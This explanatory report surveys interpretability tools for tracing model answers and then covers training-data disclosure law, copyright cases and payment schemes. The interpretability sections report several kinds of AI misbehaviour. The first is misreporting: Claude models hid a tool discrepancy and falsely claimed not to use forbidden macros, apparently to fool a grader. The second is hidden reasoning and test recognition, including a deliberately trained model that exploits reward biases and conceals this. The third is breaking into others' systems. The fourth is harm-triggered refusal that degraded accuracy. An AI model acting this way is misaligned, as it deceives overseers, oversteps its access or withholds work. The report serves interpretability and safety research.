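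## Studies of the computation behind an answer

Developers who want to know why an assistant ignored an instruction or gave a strange answer can look inside the model as well as in its training data. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To explain an answer from inside the model, developers have to establish what the activations represent and which of them led to the answer.

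*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examines a puzzling answer that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave during testing before its release. The prompt asked the model to use a code tool to solve a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The model didn't know that the tool would return 492. It answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. A reader would assume that 491 came from the tool.

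### Splitting activity into features

Single activations are hard to interpret because networks often use the same one for several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of simpler patterns, which researchers call features:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here h is the list of activations for one token, each d is a fixed list of numbers for one feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is active. There can be millions of features, but training penalises the use of many at once, so almost every a is zero for any given token. Suppose a layer had only three activations, and the list for a "bridges" feature was (1, 0, 1) and the list for a "dates" feature was (0, 1, 1). Activations of (2, 3, 5) would then be 2 times the "bridges" list plus 3 times the "dates" list.

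Researchers usually read the passages on which a feature is most active, then name it. Steerling-8B differs mainly in that its developers chose many of the concepts before training. In the arithmetic example, features labelled "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the model called the tool. An "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's output. So the model had represented both numbers by the time it answered.

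The sum is only approximate, and the part it leaves out can matter a lot. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that when researchers replace one layer's activations with an autoencoder's version of them, the model usually becomes no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The estimate is two years old and rests on extrapolation, but it suggests that a rise in loss that looks small in a paper can be serious. Bushnaq pointed out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Studying how features in different layers interact requires inserting several autoencoders at once, which may make the model's predictions even worse.

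Sparse autoencoders also produce too many features to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June reports that even short transcripts can yield thousands to millions of active features, many of them "boring" ones about grammar or particular words. The researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before splitting them into features. In one test conversation, a model wrongly gave 95, instead of 88, as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The most active features of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

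Averaging loses detail. When another model tried to pick out a turn from a set of ten using only the turn's features, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. But it chose the averaged features over the ordinary ones 77% of the time as a complete description of the turn. Averaging might help a developer notice that a model is flattering someone, but explaining why it answered 1932 would require the features for individual tokens.

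### Following features from prompt to answer

A list of active features doesn't reveal which ones the model used. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which tries to reconstruct the steps between a single prompt and its response, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Build a simplified copy of the model in which features stand in for parts of the original computation.
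2. Run the prompt and record which features are active.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
4. Discard the weakest connections, group related features and draw the rest as an "attribution graph".
5. Strengthen or suppress some of those features in the original model, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The graph for the arithmetic problem connected both numbers to the final answer. The model drew on the tool's 492, but it drew more strongly on the 491 it had worked out while reading the question. This is a fairly satisfying internal explanation of why it didn't give the tool's answer. But it starts after the model had calculated 491, so it doesn't explain how the model got that number.

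Many graphs are less informative. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one of the two Anthropic papers that introduced circuit tracing, reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A chatbot that produced such a graph for every answer would therefore have had nothing useful to show most of the time. The figure is for one method in early 2025, so it isn't a good estimate of what a leading lab could do now, but there doesn't seem to be a more recent comparable figure.

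The original graphs showed information moving from one token to another, but not why the model drew on that earlier token. The part of the network that selects earlier tokens is called attention. In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to explain this selection by finding pairs of features that together raise or lower the attention to a token.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for November 2025 used this approach to explain a whole group of wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions that researchers gave it. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing that one feature raised accuracy to 93%.

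The last step matters most, because it tests the explanation by changing the part of the computation that supposedly caused the errors. The explanation accounts for most of the drop, but not for the roughly nine questions the model still got wrong. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary. It also concerns a pattern repeated across many prompts, which gives researchers far more evidence than a single unexpected date would. A fact may be harder to trace than this behaviour, since Hochman and colleagues found that models often have backup routes for retrieving one. Suppressing a feature on the main route might then leave the answer unchanged, even if the graph is right.

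### Models that describe activations in words

Reading a graph takes a trained researcher, so several teams have taught language models to translate activations into ordinary sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model, the oracle, to accept another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, they trained a model to play a game of getting the user to guess a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game. It did better on questions unlike those in its training when its training tasks were more varied.

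It isn't always clear what an oracle's correct answer proves. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a confound called text inversion. Activations contain much information about the surrounding text, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any reader of the conversation could. For example, if the prompt asks for a date and names the Sydney Harbour Bridge, an oracle could correctly report that the model is "thinking about Sydney" without learning anything about how the model retrieves the date.

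Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained their own oracles and found that simply rephrasing a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident, made-up answers. In one test, the researchers asked why a model had given its answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names. They suspect that a question gives an oracle material for an invented answer, but they add that their simple training method probably made both problems worse.

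Their natural language autoencoder avoids questions altogether. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations for a single token and writes a short description of them. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to reproduce the activations. The training program rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor gets close to the original:

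error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

V(h) is the description, and R turns it back into a list of activations. Researchers compare the reconstruction error with the error from guessing the average activations every time. If guessing gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder gives 3, the autoencoder has explained 70% of the variance. The autoencoders in the study explained between 60% and 80%, compared with 30% to 40% before this stage of training. The descriptions didn't capture the remaining 20% to 40%, but this isn't the share of the computation left unexplained, because a small difference in the activations can have a large effect on the answer and a big one may have none.

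For the arithmetic problem, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and looked back at it, and the attribution graph confirmed this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not been planning to deceive anyone. The graph supports the claim about the two numbers much better than the claim about the model's intentions.

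### How often the descriptions are wrong

The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To make them readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. Some of the descriptions' plausible tone may come from Claude's guesses about how models work. But paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so they were not just a private code between the two copies.

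Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained false claims about the prompt at "a substantial rate", which further training did not reduce. When the model read a couplet about a carrot, the description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the text. For a text on Korean historical records, it named a real chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names and quotations. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so the researchers look for repetition and give little weight to a detail that appears once.

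These checks work because the researchers have the prompt and can compare the descriptions with it. They can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way, and a method that invents quotations might also invent reasons. One way to test such a claim is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In the couplet, the first line ends with "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they added the difference strongly enough, the rabbit disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The result is decent evidence that the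 model had planned the rhyme, but also that the description captured the plan imperfectly.

The computation required also limits everyday use. The verbaliser writes around 500 tokens for every token it describes, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. For Gemma-3-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A developer can easily devote this much computation to investigating an incident, but not to explaining every answer a popular assistant gives.

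### Reasons the model doesn't state

Asking the model to explain itself, or reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, would be much easier than studying its computation, but that reasoning can omit something that determined the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. When they also gave it instructions containing a formula that rewards even numbers, it nearly always replied with an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

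The formula's effect on the answer can be seen without interpretability tools. The researchers used their autoencoder to look for the reason, and its descriptions referred to even numbers being rewarded. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface, so the experiment shows that a model can leave out the decisive reason but not how often this happens.

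In a more troubling case, from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a programming task without using macros, a kind of shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. Its written reasoning contained nothing about misleading anyone, but the descriptions of its activations presented the false line as a way to fool a grader.

Researchers have also looked for signs in a model's activations that it recognises a test, and compared these with what the model writes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Opus 4.6 showed such signs in 16% of the runs of an evaluation of destructive coding, though it never said it was being tested. The figure was 26% on a popular programming benchmark and below 1% in real conversations with users. The signs appeared in more than 5% of runs on 10 of the study's 16 evaluations,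 and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

These percentages don't measure how often the model thought it was in a test. The researchers flagged a run if any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description that referred to an evaluation, so choosing more tokens would have produced higher percentages. The method also missed cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the autoencoder detected the model's suspicion less often than the model stated it in writing. The differences between evaluations and ordinary use are better evidence than the percentages, particularly because signs of suspicion also tended to become rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

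The written reasoning of newer models may show less of how they reach their answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, a chatbot's own account of where it got a fact will become weaker evidence of the fact's source.

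### From the computation back to the training data

Interpretability can also help with the search for training data, as *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, shows. Ordinary influence functions start from one example of the model's output, so they often favour training documents that happen to share its wording or grammar. Concept Influence starts from a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as a feature from a sparse autoencoder. In the influence formula, f then measures how strongly the model represents the concept instead of the loss on a particular answer, and the score estimates how much each training example contributes to the strength of that representation.

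Kowal and colleagues show mathematically that a much simpler method approximates Concept Influence. The simpler method scores training examples with a probe, a small classifier that detects the concept in a model's activations. The researchers tested both methods on real fine-tuning data and on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. The probes did about as well as Concept Influence and were more than ten times faster. Both methods performed comparably to classical influence functions, so the main gains were in speed and in the kind of question a developer can ask, rather than in accuracy.

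This suits a developer who wants to know which examples taught a model to flatter people, but it is less suitable for finding where a model learned that a bridge opened in 1932. A feature for "bridges" would lead to thousands of pages about bridges, and the model is unlikely to have a separate feature for the opening date of an obscure one. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) instead traces a component of the network to the data that formed it. That could explain how a model acquired a skill it uses in many answers, such as copying a name from earlier in the text, but one component may be used to recall millions of unrelated facts.

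Anthropic has already used internal explanations to find faulty training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one conversation, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the responses in the original language. An ordinary search of the fine-tuning data found such examples. The study does not report retraining the model without them to see whether the behaviour would stop.

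A more systematic test suggests how much each kind of evidence contributes. Anthropic's researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a made-up Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the programs that score models in training. They then taught the model to exploit most of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent had to discover why the model behaved this way. Agents with the natural language autoencoder but no training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without the autoencoder.

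Access to the right data helped far more than access to the model's activations. Agents that could search the first-stage corpus often tried a phrase such as "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. The autoencoder didn't help them further, but it did help agents that could search the data from every stage. Those agents did worse because they assumed the problem came from later training and mostly looked there. So an internal explanation seems most useful when nobody knows where in the training data to look, or when an outside investigator can't see the data at all.

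### Difficulties that remain

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a review by about 30 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits. It divides reverse-engineering a network into splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions, and it reports serious problems with all three steps. Sparse autoencoders leave out too much, take a lot of compute to train for large models, and assume that a model represents concepts as directions that simply add up. They also split up a model's activations rather than the mechanisms that produce them. The examples that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading about its role. Researchers have also too often treated plausible descriptions as findings rather than hypotheses.

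Since then, progress has been fastest in describing what models compute. Besides the autoencoders that write sentences, Anthropic has developed the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It measures how small changes in a layer's activations affect what comes later, and averages the results over many tokens. If someone asked when the bridge beside the Sydney Opera House opened, the lens might pick up "Harbour Bridge" as an intermediate step, even though neither the question nor the answer contains that name. Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version, which groups similar activations and discards the groups that give noisy results. This version found the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

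Testing has improved too, since researchers can now edit a sentence and measure the effect, but completeness hasn't. An intervention can establish that a model used a concept without showing what else it used. For example, the edited rhyme worked half the time, but we can't tell from this whether the plan was stored in several places, was more important at another layer, or was lost when it was translated. Each description also covers only a single token, and doesn't explain how the network gets from one to the next. Circuit tracing does attempt to explain this, which is why the two methods worked better together on the arithmetic problem than either would have alone.

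In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from a long-term effort to understand models fully to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier. The Anthropic team's priorities now include catching misbehaviour that models don't mention in their written reasoning and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. These aims fit Amodei's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027 better than the old agenda did, and some of the work is already routine. For example, the team has examined Claude's activations to find out what led it to break into other organisations' systems. Looking for root causes will probably lead the team back to the training data more often, as it did with the Russian replies.

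## Disclosure, law and payment

Anthropic could trace Claude's Russian replies to faulty training examples because it has both the model and the data. Outsiders have neither, so the public could use even a perfect citation method only if the law required developers to offer it or they chose to. Developers' disclosures and legal arguments suggest that most would be reluctant.

### Who can search a training corpus

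Tracing an answer to its training data requires a copy of the corpus and usually the model's parameters. Outsiders can get both for fully open models, such as Ai2's OLMo and the Swiss Apertus. If a developer releases only the parameters, outsiders have no data to search. The leading closed developers release neither.

Outsiders can still test a closed model by prompting it. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes how a writer could give a model part of a text and see whether it finishes the passage, which would suggest that the text was in its training data. The test isn't conclusive, because small models can complete many passages even after researchers delete every exact copy from the corpus. It also leaves writers to discover a violation, prove it and go to court themselves.

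A developer could offer citations without publishing its training data by running the search on its own machines and showing only the results. But each result would reveal a training document, so anyone who asked enough questions could learn a lot about the data.

### What the EU requires

Neither the EU nor California requires developers to identify the training data behind an individual answer. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model. This rule took effect in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 for models they released before then.

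The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training but doesn't require developers to identify specific works or disclose the exact mix of sources. They can also leave out documents an assistant fetches to answer a question. The notice is ambiguous about how developers must disclose websites, because a footnote calls for a list of the top 10% of domains by amount of content, while the main text calls for a narrative summary of that list.

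OpenAI took the less demanding approach in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026):

| Subject | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl |
| Main websites crawled | Only categories, such as research repositories, government resources and community sites |
| Private datasets from third parties | Only that they cover a diverse set of subjects |
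| Synthetic data | Text and other material from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models |

Common Crawl regularly publishes new collections of pages, and OpenAI doesn't specify which ones it used. The publisher of the council newsletter that mentions an obscure footbridge therefore couldn't tell from OpenAI's disclosure whether GPT-6 Astra had learned from the newsletter.

Other developers are similarly vague. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) describes a follow-up in August, when there were 39. Most earned a C for transparency and a C− or D for usefulness, and no developer had named the specific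 websites it crawled.

Enforcement may explain the increase. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and access to models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Regulators could learn more than the public, but when the Commission reviews the summaries, it does not plan to check whether a model was trained on particular works.

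The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a particular website. This is the closest thing to a citation. The newsletter's publisher might learn whether its site was used, but not whether the newsletter had affected any answer. The Act's new rules on marking AI-generated content don't help either, because a watermark shows that text is AI-generated but not what the AI learned from.

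### California and proposals for stricter rules

California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a summary of their training datasets since January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 12 topics the summary must cover, including the datasets' sources or owners, when the developer collected the data, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material. The law doesn't expressly require developers to list individual works.

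OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems together in five short paragraphs and names no dataset. It says OpenAI began collecting data around 2018, but the European summary says the crawled material starts in March 2013. The earlier pages may have come from someone else's crawl, but neither document explains the difference.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the California law, arguing that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard xAI's case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. Popular AI reports that xAI argues even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what data to collect. A public citation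 feature would gradually provide such an account through its answers.

Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they train on. Lawmakers were still considering it in June 2026. In Techdirt, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that compliance is practically impossible because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works and ownership online is often unclear. This is a strong objection to requiring a list of copyrighted works, but a weaker one to training data citation, because a developer can record a page's address without knowing who owns the copyright.

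Britain is moving more slowly. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty to disclose the works used in training, but in August 2026 the government promised only to look at best practice.

### How attribution could help either side in court

A reliable measure of what each work contributes would let developers negotiate licences with less guesswork, but it would also create evidence that authors could demand in a lawsuit. The law firm Jones Walker points out that even the California summaries may give authors information they have been seeking in court. In December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025).

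It is uncertain how much this evidence would matter, because US law on AI training is unsettled. Developers usually rely on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but its library of pirated books was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Another judge sided with Meta against 13 authors, who asked in June 2026 for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

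On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on material from Westlaw, a rival service, including 2,243 headnotes (short editorial summaries of points of law). *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) calls this the first decision by a US appeals court on copyright and AI training. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) interprets it as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. That reading is probably too broad, since the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

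If courts give licensing markets that much weight, accurate attribution could hurt developers. It would make licences easier to price, which would strengthen the argument that a market exists and that the developer should have paid. It could also show that an answer depended heavily on one newspaper's reporting.

But attribution could also help a developer's defence. If many documents state the same fact, the developer could argue that a particular article was worth almost nothing to it. The article's publisher would want to measure the combined effect of all those documents instead.

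Many disputes don't require attribution. Anthropic's settlement was about how the company had obtained the books, so nobody had to work out how much each one had influenced Claude. In a case about magazines, the parties disagree about what Meta used. Meta had identified only nine issues from a 17-year period, which a judge called "rather fanciful" in September 2026, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A good search of the corpus might settle what Meta used without any estimate of influence.

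Legal remedies can also make attribution harder when they require a company to destroy files, because it can't calculate the influence of a text it no longer has. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft’s first reasoning model arrives with a provenance pitch* (2026) reports that Anthropic must destroy the original pirated files within 30 days of the final judgment.

### Company promises about training data

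In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video so that creators could choose whether the company could train on them. Tracing answers to their sources, which Media Manager would not have done, also involves recognising individual works in an enormous collection.

OpenAI planned to release its opt-out tool by 2025 but missed that date. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025), on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes a former employee who told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority", and couldn't remember anyone working on it. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) mentions no update after August 2024, when a spokesperson said the tool was still in development.

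There is no sign that OpenAI has released Media Manager since. The company's September 2026 summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention the tool in its account of how creators can opt out. It refers instead to robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Photographers can use this on their own sites, but it won't stop a crawler from collecting copies of their photographs on other sites.

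Business customers have more bargaining power than individual creators. ComplexDiscovery reports that companies buying generative AI now routinely ask sellers to document their data licences and keep records of where the data came from. In June 2026 Microsoft tried to meet this demand by advertising new models trained on "clean and appropriately licensed" datasets. But its technical paper describes a crawl of about 1.2 trillion web pages, filtered to about 794 billion. Willison concluded that the models have the same licensing problems as other major LLMs. Customers could ask for the right to inspect the data to check such claims, but inspection wouldn't give them a source for each answer.

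### Lanier's data dignity

Jaron Lanier, a scientist at Microsoft, has argued for years that people should get credit for the data they provide, an idea he calls "data dignity". Chartable's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* summarises a talk in which Lanier applied the idea to large models. He proposes thinking of a model as a collaboration among the people whose work it learned from, rather than as a participant in its own right. The explanation of an answer would focus on how much each contribution influenced it, which could become the basis for payment.

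Microsoft began recruiting interns for the summer of 2025 to work on what it calls "training-time provenance". Its *Research Intern* listing gives two reasons for the project. The first is safety, because if a disguised request led a model to draw on articles about bomb making, the documents that influenced the answer could reveal the danger even though the wording of the request did not. The second is to recognize, and potentially pay, people who contribute valuable data, in the hope of creating new kinds of creative work.

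The listing proposes training models, starting with small ones, in a way that makes influence easy to estimate. This could avoid some of the difficulty of reconstructing influence after training. The later *DataDignity* study, which Lanier co-wrote, looked for documents that support an answer but didn't measure their influence.

### Deciding what deserves credit

Lanier's proposal needs a rule for what counts as a contribution. Wührl and colleagues argue that no single rule would suit everyone, because a novelist may want money while an academic may be happy with a citation. They propose that the people affected first agree on a particular use of AI, then negotiate what attribution should achieve, and then choose a method.

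A work could earn credit by resembling the output, by having a causal effect on the model, or by being in the training data. Resemblance is the easiest for people to understand, but most existing tools measure general similarity rather than, for instance, a shared story arc. Causal methods require a lot of computation, and their results may make little sense to the people they are supposed to reward. Rewarding every work in the training data would require the least computation, but developers would have to open their records.

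Wührl and colleagues also suggest rules for choosing among similar sources, such as favouring the oldest. That rule would reduce the incentive to publish copies, which Shapley values reward. But it could favour an early rumour over the reporting that confirmed it.

As an ambitious example, they imagine an assistant for fiction writers. Authors would share a licence fee for training and receive a small payment whenever the assistant suggested something close to a rare element of their work, with a larger payment if the user adopted it. The scheme depends on much better searches for similar plots and characters. Because it would pay for resemblance, an author could earn money for a plot the model had learned from someone else.

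### Paying for contributions

Some payment schemes already exist, but they don't necessarily measure what a model learned in training. ProRata, a company that runs an AI search service for news, has a deal with a group representing 99% of Denmark's news industry organisations. According to Wührl and colleagues, ProRata promises on its website to give content partners half of its revenue, though the financial terms of the Danish deal are secret. The service credits articles it retrieves for an answer, so it doesn't need to search training data. Wührl and colleagues present the deal as evidence that publishers will accept this kind of attribution, not that it divides the money accurately.

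In 2025, the Swedish music rights society STIM launched a licence for AI companies that relies on technology from Sureel, which claims to trace generated music to the works that influenced it. Retraining a music model without certain songs would test this claim better than asking listeners which songs sound alike.

The choice of method could make a large difference to what people earn. If an AI answer brings in two cents and half goes to its sources, a newspaper credited with 60% of the influence would earn $6,000 from a million such answers. If another method credited it with 10%, it would earn $1,000. Random errors might largely cancel out over a million answers, so a method too unreliable for individual citations could still pay people fairly. But a consistent bias, such as always favouring long articles, would still skew the payments.

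Companies can avoid this problem by paying a flat fee. Wührl and colleagues count at least 26 licensing deals that publishers and platforms have made without creators' consent. They also note that general licences can meet some financial demands without detailed attribution. A flat fee costs less to administer than an influence search for every answer, and it reveals much less about the training data. Demands for payment may therefore lead to more licences but not more citations, which would do little for writers who mainly want recognition.
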